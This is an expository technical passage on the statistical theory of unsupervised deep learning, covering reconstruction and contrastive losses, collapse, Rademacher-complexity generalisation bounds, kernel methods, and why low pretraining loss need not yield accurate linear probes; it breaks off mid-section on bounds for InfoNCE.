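# Statistical theory of unsupervised deep learning: what is proved about how learned representations generalise

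## Learning representations without labels, and what a generalisation guarantee says

Representation learning turns raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph or the waveform of a recording, into a shorter list of numbers that later calculations can use more easily. A function called the encoder, $f$, maps an input $x$ of $d$ numbers to a vector of $k$ numbers, called the representation of $x$. In unsupervised representation learning, researchers fit the encoder to unlabelled data, such as photographs without captions or heartbeat recordings without diagnoses.

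Statisticians were learning representations without labels long before neural networks. Principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from 1901, finds the $k$ perpendicular directions along which a data set varies most and describes each data point by its position along them. Since the early 2010s, deep neural networks have largely taken over. A deep network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss. Statisticians can calculate how many samples PCA needs for its directions to be reliable. Few such calculations exist for deep encoders trained without labels, and most cover simplified models.

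### Pretraining, freezing and probing

Researchers usually train an encoder on one problem and use it on another, so the work has two stages. In the first they choose a pretraining loss, which they can compute from the inputs alone, and adjust the encoder to make it small on $n$ unlabelled samples. Then they freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change. In the second stage they take up a downstream task, a prediction problem with only $n_L$ labelled samples, and fit a linear predictor on the frozen representation. This predictor is the linear probe. For a task with $r$ classes it has the form

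$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(B f(x) + b),$$

where softmax turns $r$ scores into $r$ probabilities that sum to one. The second stage changes only the matrix $B$ and the vector $b$. In *TransECG-SSL* (2026), which concerns the detection of abnormal heart rhythms, the encoder turns each heartbeat into $k = 128$ numbers. A probe that sorted heartbeats into five classes would then have 645 numbers to fit, few enough for a modest set of labels.

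Pretraining without labels helps most when labels are scarce. ImageNet is a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. A network trained from scratch on a labelled 1% of it classifies 25.4% of the test images correctly. In *Barlow Twins*, Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021) pretrained a network on the photographs without labels, then continued training the whole network on the labelled 1%, and reached 55.0%. When they instead froze the encoder and trained only a linear probe, using all the labels, they reached 73.2%, compared with 76.5% for the same kind of network trained with labels throughout.

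The probe also provides a way to evaluate a representation. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, define the linear probe error of an encoder as the error rate of the best possible linear classifier on its output. A probe fitted on $n_L$ labels will generally do somewhat worse. Linear probe error reflects only the information that a linear rule can use, which may be less than the representation contains. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained an encoder on unlabelled speech and found that a linear probe identified 64.6% of the speech sounds. A probe with one hidden layer identified 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a fully supervised network.

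### Reconstruction

Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, sort current pretraining losses into two families, reconstruction and joint embedding. A reconstruction model adds a second function, the decoder $g$, which maps the representation back to the space of inputs. Training lowers the squared reconstruction error

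$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rec}}(f,g)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert x_i-g(f(x_i))\rVert^2 .$$

Together, $f$ and $g$ form an autoencoder. When $k$ is smaller than $d$, the encoder generally has to discard some information, and minimising this loss makes it discard whatever adds least to the squared error. If $f$ and $g$ are both linear, the best autoencoder keeps the same subspace as PCA but does not recover PCA's individual axes.

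Two variants reconstruct the original input from an altered version. A denoising autoencoder receives $x$ with random noise added and is trained to return the clean $x$. A masked autoencoder receives $x$ with parts missing, such as patches of a photograph or words of a sentence, and is trained to fill them in. If $x^+$ is the altered input, the term inside the sum becomes $\lVert x_i-g(f(x_i^+))\rVert^2$. Such an alteration is called an augmentation, meaning a random change that is assumed to preserve the input's meaning.

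A small reconstruction error does not make a representation useful. Esser and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points in the plane, centred at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Each class has variance 1 horizontally and 3 vertically. The distance between the classes raises the overall horizontal variance to 2, still below 3, so a linear autoencoder with $k=1$ keeps only the vertical coordinate. That coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so a probe on it can do no better than chance, however many unlabelled points the autoencoder was trained on.

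### Joint embedding and collapse

Joint embedding does not use a decoder. It pairs a sample, the anchor $x$, with a related sample, the positive $x^+$, which is usually an augmentation of the same original, such as another crop of a photograph or a copy with altered colours. Training brings $f(x)$ and $f(x^+)$ together. The choice of augmentation introduces outside knowledge. Random crops, for example, assume that an object's position in the frame does not matter. This assumption can be wrong. Esser and colleagues note that cropping a medical scan may cut out the tumour.

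A loss that depends only on the distance between each anchor and its positives can be minimised by an encoder that returns the same vector for every input, so its output carries no information. This failure is called collapse, and the losses in this family differ mainly in how they prevent it.

Contrastive losses do so with negatives, unrelated samples $x_1^-,\dots,x_m^-$ that training pushes away from the anchor. The best known is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, gave it the form that most later work uses, in a method they named SimCLR. With $s(x,x')$ for the cosine of the angle between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, and a positive constant $\tau$, the temperature,

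$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NCE}}(f)=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^m e^{s(x,x_j^-)/\tau}}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that the model picks the positive out of $m+1$ candidates. A collapsed encoder cannot distinguish the candidates, so the fraction is $1/(m+1)$ and the loss is $\log(m+1)$, the same as for a uniform random guess. Chen and colleagues used batches of up to 8,192 photographs, each augmented twice. The largest batch gives $m = 16{,}382$ negatives for every positive pair and a random-guess loss of about 9.7. They computed the similarity on the output of a projection head, a small network placed after the encoder, and discarded the head before fitting the probe. Their loss and probe therefore use different vectors, whereas the formulas here use $f$ for both.

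Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the value of InfoNCE yields a lower bound on the mutual information between the two halves of a pair, which measures how much one half reveals about the other. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their corrected version estimates it accurately but did not improve performance on downstream tasks.

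The spectral contrastive loss of HaoChen and colleagues replaces the logarithm with squares, which makes it far easier to analyse:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SC}}(f)=-2\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big].$$

Here $x^-$ is an augmentation of an independently drawn sample. If there are two equally common kinds of image, and no augmented image can come from both, the best constant encoder returns a vector of length 1 and has loss $-2+1=-1$. Another encoder sends one kind to $(\sqrt2,0)$ and the other to $(0,\sqrt2)$. Its positive pairs contribute $-4$ to the loss. Its negative pairs contribute 4 when both images are of the same kind, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. The total is $-2$, so a collapsed encoder no longer minimises the loss.

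Barlow Twins, the loss of Zbontar and colleagues, needs no negatives. It uses a $k\times k$ table $C$ of correlations between the coordinates of the anchors' representations and those of the positives', after subtracting each coordinate's average over the batch:

$$C_{ab}=\frac{\sum_i f_a(x_i)\,f_b(x_i^+)}{\sqrt{\sum_i f_a(x_i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i f_b(x_i^+)^2}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{BT}}(f)=\sum_{a=1}^k (C_{aa}-1)^2+\lambda\sum_{a\neq b}C_{ab}^2 .$$

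The first term pushes each coordinate to agree across a pair. A coordinate that never varies has no correlation with anything, so it cannot reach the target of 1. The first term still allows a milder collapse, in which all $k$ coordinates carry the same signal. Every entry of $C$ is then 1, and the second term, weighted by a constant $\lambda>0$, adds $\lambda k(k-1)$ to the loss. Zbontar and colleagues measured a probe accuracy of 71.4% on ImageNet with the full loss in a shortened training run. The first term alone gave 57.3%, and the second alone gave 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 categories.

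Some successful methods have no such penalty. BYOL and SimSiam only maximise the similarity of positives, so a constant encoder is among the minimisers of their loss. They avoid this solution in practice by treating the two branches of the network differently during training. Zbontar and colleagues remark that one cannot describe these methods as the optimisation of an overall objective. This is awkward for theorists, who normally start by characterising the minimiser of the loss.

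### What it means to generalise

Training can directly lower the average of each of these losses over the $n$ samples. The population risk is the expected loss over the distribution that produced the samples, and the generalisation gap is the difference between this risk and the training average.

An example with labels shows how to bound the gap. Suppose a blood test returns a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Patients above 0.5 are ill, but one recorded diagnosis in ten is wrong. A researcher who does not know the cut-off has $n_L=100$ patients and picks the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on them. That threshold is 0.55 and makes 8 mistakes, so the training error is 8%. Among new patients, the true cut-off would disagree with 10% of the recorded diagnoses. The researcher's threshold adds 4 points to this, because 5% of patients fall between 0.50 and 0.55, and for them it disagrees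 with the recorded diagnosis 90% of the time instead of 10%. The population risk is therefore 14%, and the gap is 6 points.

The researcher, of course, never sees the 14%. Nor is the 8% an honest estimate, since the threshold won its place by doing well on these very patients. Uniform convergence gets round this by bounding the gap for every candidate rule at once, so that the bound holds for whichever rule the training selects. How large the bound has to be depends on how flexible the set of candidates $\mathcal H$ is, and Rademacher complexity measures that flexibility. Replace the diagnoses with coin flips $\sigma_i=\pm1$, find the candidate that agrees with them best, and average over all the ways the coins can fall:

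$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1{n_L}\sum_{i=1}^{n_L}\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right],\qquad h(x_i)=\pm1 .$$

A single fixed rule scores 0. The set of all conceivable rules scores 1, because some member of it matches any sequence of flips. Thresholds score 0.594 on 4 patients and 0.150 on 100. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the patients, every threshold then satisfies

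$$\text{population risk}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n_L}} .$$

At $\delta=0.05$ and 100 patients, the last two terms sum to $0.150+0.122=0.272$. The researcher can guarantee an error of at most about 35%, while the true error is 14%. With 10,000 patients, the two terms shrink to 0.028. With 4 patients, they exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The same happens at any sample size if the candidates are networks large enough to fit the coin flips.

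The same argument applies to pretraining when one of the losses above replaces the count of mistakes and a set of encoders replaces the thresholds, though it needs some changes for losses that compare samples with one another. It gives a bound on the pretraining loss for new unlabelled data, but this doesn't guarantee that a probe will be accurate. In the two-class example above, the linear autoencoder generalises very well, since with enough data its reconstruction error on new points is about what it was in training, yet its probe does no better than chance. A complete guarantee must therefore also bound the probe's error in terms of the pretraining loss, which requires some assumption connecting the augmentations with the labels. HaoChen and colleagues prove both bounds for their loss. In their theorem, the number of unlabelled samples required is polynomial in the Rademacher complexity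 of the set of encoders (and in some other quantities), while the number of labelled samples only has to grow in proportion to $k$.

### Kernels, and networks that behave like them

A kernel method is the natural alternative to a deep encoder. It applies a linear method to features that are fixed before the data are seen. The features come from a map $\phi$, which may have infinitely many coordinates, and the kernel is their inner product $\kappa(x,x')=\langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$, which measures how similar two inputs are. For inputs with two coordinates, $\kappa(x,x')=(x^\top x')^2$ is the kernel of the features $(x_1^2,\sqrt2\,x_1x_2,x_2^2)$. A rule that is linear in these three features can have a curved boundary in the original plane, such as an ellipse.

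The functions $x\mapsto\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle$ form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Bounding their norm in this space limits the Rademacher complexity even when $\phi$ has infinitely many coordinates. By the representer theorem, for a wide range of losses with a penalty on the norm, the best $w$ is a linear combination of $\phi(x_1),\dots,\phi(x_n)$. A computer can find the coefficients from the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values without computing $\phi$.

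A kernel encoder has the form $f(x)=W\phi(x)$, where training chooses the $k$ rows of $W$ and $\phi$ stays fixed. The classical example is kernel PCA, which applies ordinary PCA to $\phi(x)$. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Non-Parametric Representation Learning with Kernels*, built kernel versions of two contrastive losses and of the autoencoder. They found that the classical representer theorem does not always cover such problems, and proved extensions that do. Networks and kernel encoders can therefore be trained on the same pretraining loss and compared, which a fair test of whether depth helps requires.

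A very wide network can itself turn into a kernel method. Let $\theta$ stand for all its weights and $\theta_0$ for their random starting values. If training moves the weights only slightly, then for each output coordinate

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0),$$

and the right-hand side is linear in $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$ does not depend on the training data, so it acts as a fixed feature map. Its kernel, $\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)^\top\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x')$, is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For squared loss on labelled data, theorists have proved that the approximation becomes exact as the width $M$ goes to infinity; without labels it depends on the loss. Where it holds, the theory of kernels applies to the network, but for the same reason the network has no advantage over its kernel. An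 advantage would have to come from feature learning, that is, from training in which the hidden layers adapt to the data and no fixed kernel describes the result.

### The two open questions

In September 2025 Esser and colleagues posed two questions about this field. The first was "What are the statistical properties of unsupervised deep learning models?" In the terms above, an answer would describe how the population risk and the probe error depend on $n$, $n_L$, $d$ and $k$. The second was whether there are "provable benefits of deeper networks and attention mechanism over kernel methods" when the data have no labels. Attention is the characteristic operation of transformers, the networks behind current language models. It replaces the description of each word or image patch with a weighted average over the others, with weights computed from the input. Settling the second question in favour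 of networks requires a separation, which is a proof that they succeed with resources that are insufficient for every kernel method in some class.

The same survey contains a small simulation of what a theory should explain. The data lie on two intersecting discs in three dimensions, one disc per class, with 15 labelled points and between 10 and 1,000 unlabelled ones. A kernel classifier trained on the labelled points alone reaches about 70% accuracy. Adding unlabelled points improves accuracy when they are used to learn a representation with VICReg, a close relative of Barlow Twins, but not with kernel PCA. The gain is most striking when the augmentation rotates each point within its own disc, though this requires knowing which disc the point belongs to. Kernel PCA uses no augmentation, so the comparison does not show whether depth helps.

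Both questions matter in practice because people now use pretrained encoders for tasks that nobody had in mind during training. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, describe an encoder that Meta trained without labels, with 6.7 billion weights and $k=4096$. Its training data included 1,689 million images selected from public Instagram posts. They report that the frozen encoder matches or beats specialised systems in object detection and image segmentation. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) tests the frozen encoder, with a small trained classifier on top, on seven collections of chest X-rays. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, used DINOv3 to locate doctored regions in photographs and improved on the best earlier method by 17.0 points of F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both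 misses and false alarms. They added small trainable matrices inside the frozen network, so their result is not that of a linear probe alone. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) uses linear probes on frozen encoders for sound, images and video to measure how much of a deepfake benchmark general-purpose features can already solve.

Xu (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, found that in models that handle images and text together, a vision encoder trained from scratch along with the language model did as well as a pretrained one at equal total compute. This finding applies to models that get a large joint training run. Someone with a few hundred labelled X-rays still has to rely on an encoder trained elsewhere, and would like to know in advance whether it will work.

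That is hard to tell from the pretraining run, because an encoder can get better for some tasks while getting worse for others. Siméoni and colleagues fitted linear probes at intervals while their largest model trained. Accuracy at classifying whole images rose throughout, but accuracy at segmentation (labelling every pixel) fell after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early level. They then added a term to the loss, which repaired the decline. A bound on the pretraining loss alone could not have shown that performance on the two tasks would differ.

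## Why theory built for labelled data does not carry over

In supervised learning, training lowers the average error on labelled examples, and a bound on the generalisation gap then limits the error on new ones. This argument fails for pretraining for four reasons. First, the loss that training lowers differs from the error that matters later. Second, many pretraining losses are not averages over separate samples. Third, the minimisers of these losses form continuous families, whereas classical statistics assumes a single minimiser. Fourth, theorists know little about which minimiser training reaches.

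### A low loss with a useless representation

Pretraining involves two risks: the population value of the pretraining loss and the error of a probe on the downstream task. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) use artificial data to show that the first may be a poor predictor of the second. Each input is a random list of $d=50$ signs, $+1$ or $-1$. A linear rule on the first $s=10$ signs determines the label. The augmentation keeps these ten and multiplies the other 40 by a random factor between 0 and 1. It looks ideal because it changes only the signs that don't affect the label.

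However, shrinking a number does not change its sign. One encoder might output the first ten coordinates, and another the signs of coordinates 11 to 20. Each encoder gives the same vector for every augmentation of an input, and for both encoders that vector is a uniformly random list of ten signs. Every contrastive loss therefore has the same value for the two encoders, even with unlimited data. Yet a probe on the first encoder classifies every input correctly, while a probe on the second does no better than chance.

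Saunshi and colleagues trained several encoders on 50,000 such inputs and tested probes on another 12,500. Weight decay, in the fourth row, penalises large weights.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A minimiser of the loss, useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| A minimiser of the loss, useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
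| Trained linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The trained encoder with the highest loss has the most accurate probe. A linear encoder cannot compute a sign, so any weight it puts on a shrunken coordinate makes its output vary between augmentations, which raises the loss. The two networks have the same architecture and almost the same loss, but their accuracies differ by 15 points, so the training procedure also matters.

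The same failure occurs whenever the augmentations are disjoint, meaning that no augmented input could have come from two different originals. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely inputs, half of them in each class. Averaging any encoder's output over the augmentations of each input cannot raise the loss, because the loss is convex in the inner products. This leaves $N$ vectors, one per input. Shuffling these vectors among the inputs doesn't change the loss, because all pairs of different inputs enter it in the same way, but it does change which vectors belong to which class. For example, if two dog images and two cat images are mapped to the corners of a square, a straight line can separate the classes when the dogs are at neighbouring corners, but not after a shuffle moves them to opposite corners.

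Linear rules in $k$ dimensions can divide $N$ vectors into two classes in only about $N^k$ ways, far fewer than the number of ways to distribute the labels. Some shuffle must therefore defeat all of them. Saunshi and colleagues prove that for every encoder there is another whose contrastive loss is no higher and for which

$$\text{probe error}\;\ge\;\frac12-O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k\log N}{N}}\right).$$

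With $N=50{,}000$ and $k=128$, the constants in the proof imply that this error is at least 38%. No bound that depends only on the augmentations, the value of the loss and $k$ can be lower than that, however good the actual encoder is. More unlabelled data would not lower this limit, because the result already concerns population losses.

One term in the 2021 bound of HaoChen and colleagues divides the encoder's excess pretraining loss by the square of an eigenvalue gap, which depends on how much the augmentations of different inputs overlap. If the augmentations of different inputs never overlap, the gap is zero for any $k<N$ and the bound is infinite. If someone can trace augmented inputs back to their originals with error rate $\rho$, the gap is at most $2\rho/(1-k/N)$.

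Saunshi and colleagues tested real augmentations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network to identify which of 5,000 photographs of the same class had produced a given augmented image, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. With $\rho=0.005$ and $k$ much smaller than $N$, the gap is at most about 0.01 and its square about 0.0001. The bound is then informative only for encoders whose loss is extremely close to the minimum.

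Contrastive learning works on these photographs anyway, though how well depends on the network. Saunshi and colleagues compared a ResNet, which applies the same small filters all over the image, with a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images. Under the full set of SimCLR augmentations, all three showed a similar relation between loss and accuracy. Differences appeared when the researchers removed random cropping, and were largest when they replaced 16 pixels of every augmented image with a code identifying the original photograph, which makes the augmentations exactly disjoint. The transformer and the Mixer then reached a much lower contrastive loss than the ResNet, but their probes did little better than chance, while the ResNet's accuracy did not suffer. All these measurements used unseen images, so overfitting does not explain the failure.

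The older bounds do not account for accuracy even with the full set of standard augmentations. The same team trained a slightly modified ResNet with exactly those augmentations, subtracting the average representation of each class during training, and it reached a small contrastive loss but poor accuracy.

Results on text were similar. On news articles in four topics, a model that averages word vectors reached about 90% accuracy with every augmentation the team tried. A transformer failed when the augmentation dropped 30% of the words, despite a very low contrastive loss. It also failed when the augmentation returned one half of the article, but succeeded when the augmentation sometimes returned the whole article. This is odd under the older theory, because adding the unaltered article makes different articles less likely to overlap.

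### Putting the network into the bound

A guarantee that covers these cases has to use the set of encoders $\mathcal F$ that the network can represent. Saunshi and colleagues prove one for linear encoders. In the example with 50 signs, if the label is the first coordinate, the probe error is at most $32s$ times the gap between the encoder's spectral contrastive loss and that of the best linear encoder. With $s=10$, this bound is better than guessing when the gap is below $1/640$.

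HaoChen and Ma (2022) extend the idea to nonlinear networks in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*. They analyse the loss

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\big\lVert \mathbb E[f(x)f(x)^\top]-I\big\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $I$ is the $k\times k$ identity matrix and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The second term prevents collapse. The inputs must divide into $k$ groups, each with a single label, such that a positive pair straddles two groups with probability at most $\alpha$. The network must be able to represent the encoder that outputs the $i$-th unit vector on group $i$. It must also be unable to split a group cleanly. For every linear function $g$ of an encoder in $\mathcal F$, and for $x$, $x^+$ and an independent $x'$ in the same group,

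$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(g(x)-g(x'))^2\big]}\;\ge\;\beta .$$

If $\lambda$ is large enough, the encoder in $\mathcal F$ that minimises the loss then has a linear probe whose squared error is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-\alpha},$$

where $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the probabilities of the largest and smallest groups. For ten equal groups with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.5$, the bound is 0.022. If $\mathcal F$ contained every function and the augmentations were disjoint, some $g$ would be constant on the augmentations of each image but differ between images. The ratio would then be zero and the bound infinite, in agreement with Saunshi and colleagues. With a real network $\beta$ can be positive, since the network may be unable to represent such a $g$.

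In a version of the 50-sign example where the label is one of the first ten signs, HaoChen and Ma prove that a linear encoder with $k=10$ allows a probe with no error. But without a restriction on the encoder, useless minimisers exist for every $k$ up to $2^{49}$, about $5.6\times10^{14}$. The proof uses a sharper form of the theorem, which counts the independent functions in $\mathcal F$ that stay nearly constant across positive pairs. The example has 1,024 groups, one for each combination of the ten signs, but only ten such linear functions.

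In another example, the label depends on a patch of $s$ neighbouring numbers at an unknown place in a list of $d$. A convolutional network, which slides the same filters along the list, needs only $k=2^s$, whereas for a fully connected layer, useless minimisers exist whenever $k$ is below $d\,2^{s-1}$. With $d=50$ and $s=3$, these values are 8 and 200.

The assumption that the network cannot split the groups is hard to check on real data. HaoChen and Ma tested it indirectly on CIFAR-10 by training networks to produce $k$ uncorrelated outputs that vary as little as possible across positive pairs. The average squared difference per output rose from 0.131 at $k=10$ to 0.521 at $k=300$ for one ResNet, and from 0.072 to 0.389 for a vision transformer. The augmentations overlap so rarely that an unrestricted encoder could keep this difference near zero at $k=300$, so the rise suggests that architecture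 limits the splits. But a high value may also mean that training missed a better encoder.

The theorem requires $k$ to equal the number of groups. With a larger $k$, the encoder may learn wrong features and omit right ones. The theorem also does not cover the training algorithm, so it cannot explain the 15-point effect of weight decay. Later work still supports the main point. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when a sampling condition called diversity fails, the contrastive loss does not recover the geometry of the variables that generated the data, even with unlimited data, unless the encoder's structure is constrained.

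### Losses that tie samples together

For classification error or squared error, each labelled example contributes its own term to the training loss. The average of these terms for a fixed rule is an unbiased estimate of its population risk, and most generalisation bounds start from this fact. Barlow Twins lacks this property. Theorists usually study a simplified form of it, with $\lambda=1$ and without the division by standard deviations. For each pair, let

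$$A_i=\tfrac12\big(f(x_i)f(x_i^+)^\top+f(x_i^+)f(x_i)^\top\big),\qquad \mathcal L(f)=\Big\lVert \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n A_i-I\Big\rVert_F^2 .$$

Barlow Twins averages over pairs before squaring, so its loss does not split into one term per pair. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) describes the population version as a function of an expected matrix instead of an expected loss.

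Someone used to supervised learning would define the population risk as the expected loss on one new pair, $\mathbb E\,\lVert A-I\rVert_F^2$. Esser and colleagues point out that this is always at least $k-2$. The matrix $A$ turns every vector into a combination of $f(x)$ and $f(x^+)$, so its rank is at most 2. At least $k-2$ of its eigenvalues $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are therefore zero. Since $A$ is symmetric,

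$$\lVert A-I\rVert_F^2=\sum_{j=1}^k(\mu_j-1)^2\;\ge\;k-2,$$

because each zero eigenvalue adds 1. One can even raise the floor to $k-1$. The other two eigenvalues are $\tfrac12\big(f(x)^\top f(x^+)\pm\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(x^+)\rVert\big)$, and the one with the minus sign is never positive, so it also adds at least 1.

Subtracting the floor would not fix the per-pair risk, because the risk also ranks encoders wrongly. Let $k=128$, and suppose the data contain 128 equally common kinds of input. A perfect encoder sends both members of a pair of kind $j$ to $\sqrt{128}$ times the $j$-th unit vector. The population average of $A$ is then the identity, so the population loss is 0, but the loss on any single pair is $127^2+127=16{,}256$. A collapsed encoder that always returns the first unit vector has a loss of 127 on any single pair, which is 128 times smaller.

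The discrepancy is a variance:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert A-I\rVert_F^2=\lVert \mathbb E[A]-I\rVert_F^2+\mathbb E\,\lVert A-\mathbb E[A]\rVert_F^2 .$$

A good encoder must give different outputs for different inputs, so its outputs have large variance. *Infinite Width Limits of Self Supervised Neural Networks* (2024) therefore defines the population loss through $\lVert\mathbb E[A]-I\rVert_F$ and, for kernel encoders, bounds the gap between this loss and its training value.

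The variance also matters in practice because networks train on batches. For a batch of $b$ independent pairs, the expected loss of the perfect encoder above is $16{,}256/b$, which at $b=100$ is about 163, still higher than the collapsed encoder's 127. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) derives a similar bias for the original loss with its normalisation. At a fixed batch size, the expected batch loss and the population loss have different minimisers, which agree only as the batch grows. The paper offers this as an explanation of why Barlow Twins needs large batches. Using only distinct pairs removes part of the bias, but not the part from dividing by the batch's own variance.

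Contrastive losses compare each sample with other samples, called negatives, so the comparisons are not independent. If every sample in a set of 1,000 serves as a negative for every other, the loss contains 999,000 comparisons built from only 1,000 independent draws, and replacing one sample changes 1,998 of them. Bounds that treat the comparisons as independent are therefore wrong, but theorists have derived others that allow for the dependence.

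### Minimisers that can rotate

Classical statistics describes an estimator by the limit it converges to and its fluctuations around that limit, which presupposes a single best set of weights. Contrastive losses depend on the representation only through inner products, and applying the same $k\times k$ rotation or reflection $Q$ to every output leaves these unchanged, since $(Qf(x))^\top Qf(x')=f(x)^\top f(x')$. The simplified Barlow Twins loss has the same symmetry. For a linear encoder $f(x)=Wx$, every matrix $QW$ therefore fits exactly as well as $W$.

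As Tinati and Tu (2026) note in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, this rotational symmetry rules out both consistency and asymptotic normality for the weights. More data cannot make two training runs reach the same weights. One run may end at $W$ and another at $-W$, and their average is zero, which is a collapsed encoder. The usual formula for the weights' fluctuations also fails, because it inverts the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and here that matrix has no inverse. If the encoder uses all $k$ of its outputs, the loss is flat along at least $k(k-1)/2$ directions, one for each independent direction of small rotation. For $k=128$, that is 8,128 directions.

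Rotating the representation by $Q$ does not change what a linear probe can predict, since $BQ^\top$ on the rotated representation gives the same predictions as $B$ on the original. An analysis should therefore track what all the rotated solutions have in common, as Tinati and Tu do to recover a limit theory. But a claim about a single coordinate of the representation, for example that it detects wheels, has no stable meaning when rotation leaves the loss unchanged.

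### Where training ends

Rotations do not harm the probe, but the useless encoders of Saunshi and colleagues do, so it matters which minimisers training reaches. This question has partial answers for supervised networks. According to Esser and colleagues, existing studies of training dynamics deal mainly with squared, logistic and hinge losses, and the last two are standard for classification. Results for general losses cover only a few training steps or make strong assumptions about the data.

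Joint-embedding training differs from regression even for a linear encoder with one input and one output, $f(x)=wx$. If $\gamma>0$ is the average product of the two members of a pair, the simplified Barlow Twins loss is $(\gamma w^2-1)^2$. Squared-error regression would give a parabola in $w$, with one minimum that gradient descent reaches from any starting point. This loss has two minima, at $\pm1/\sqrt\gamma$, and its slope is zero at $w=0$, so training that starts there never moves. From a small nonzero start, the magnitude of $w$ at first grows at a rate proportional to its size. With many inputs and outputs, these effects interact.

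Supervised learning also has no finished theory of generalisation for theorists to borrow. Uniform convergence bounds are very loose for supervised deep networks and do not follow experimental trends. Measuring how much the hidden layers adapt during training might work better. Göring, London and colleagues (2025) tested several such measures in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*. They trained networks on staircase functions, which are sums of products such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$. With more than about 1,000 labelled examples, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of the corresponding neural tangent kernels.

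The tangent kernel changed more during training on true labels than on shuffled ones, so the size of the change seemed at first to track this advantage. Rescaling the network's output removed the difference but hardly changed the error on new data. The amount of feature learning is therefore not a reliable measure of how good the features are, even with labels, when the task that defines "good" is known in advance.

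### Two discs and fifteen labels

In the two-disc simulation by Esser and colleagues, extra unlabelled points helped VICReg but not kernel PCA. A successful theory would have to predict this difference. The researchers gave each encoder $k=2$ outputs, trained a linear classifier on its representations of the 15 labelled points, and averaged the accuracy over 100 runs.

They also used the kernel classifier that had reached 70% from the labels alone to label the unlabelled points, then retrained it on the result. This did not improve it, so unlabelled points are evidently not useful in themselves here.

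VICReg was tested with two augmentations, rotation within the disc and a mask that sets each coordinate to zero with probability one half. With rotation and few unlabelled points, VICReg did about as well as kernel PCA, and its advantage appeared only as $n$ increased. At $n=1{,}000$, both versions of VICReg almost separated the two classes among 500 test points, whereas kernel PCA left them mixed. Masking requires no knowledge of the classes, so the improvement does not depend entirely on the information about them that rotation supplies.

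A bound for labelled data cannot account for this pattern. The last term in the uniform convergence bound for the blood test was $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n_L)}$. With 15 labels and $\delta=0.05$, this term equals 0.316, so even a classifier with no training errors and no complexity penalty has a guaranteed accuracy of only 68%. That figure is the same for $n=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, and for kernel PCA and VICReg.

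## Bounds on the contrastive loss for new data

The uniform convergence bound from the blood-test example also holds for contrastive losses, up to constants, if each sample is a whole tuple (an anchor, its positive and $m$ negatives) and the $n$ tuples are independent. It is harder to determine how the Rademacher complexity in this bound depends on $m$, because each term of the loss involves $m+2$ encoder outputs.

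### Does the bound grow with the number of negatives?

For one tuple, the InfoNCE loss is $\log(1+\sum_j e^{-v_j})$, where the $m$ margins are $v_j=(s(x,x^+)-s(x,x_j^-))/\tau$. The loss depends on the encoder only through these margins. To bound the complexity, one bounds how much the loss can change when the margins change.

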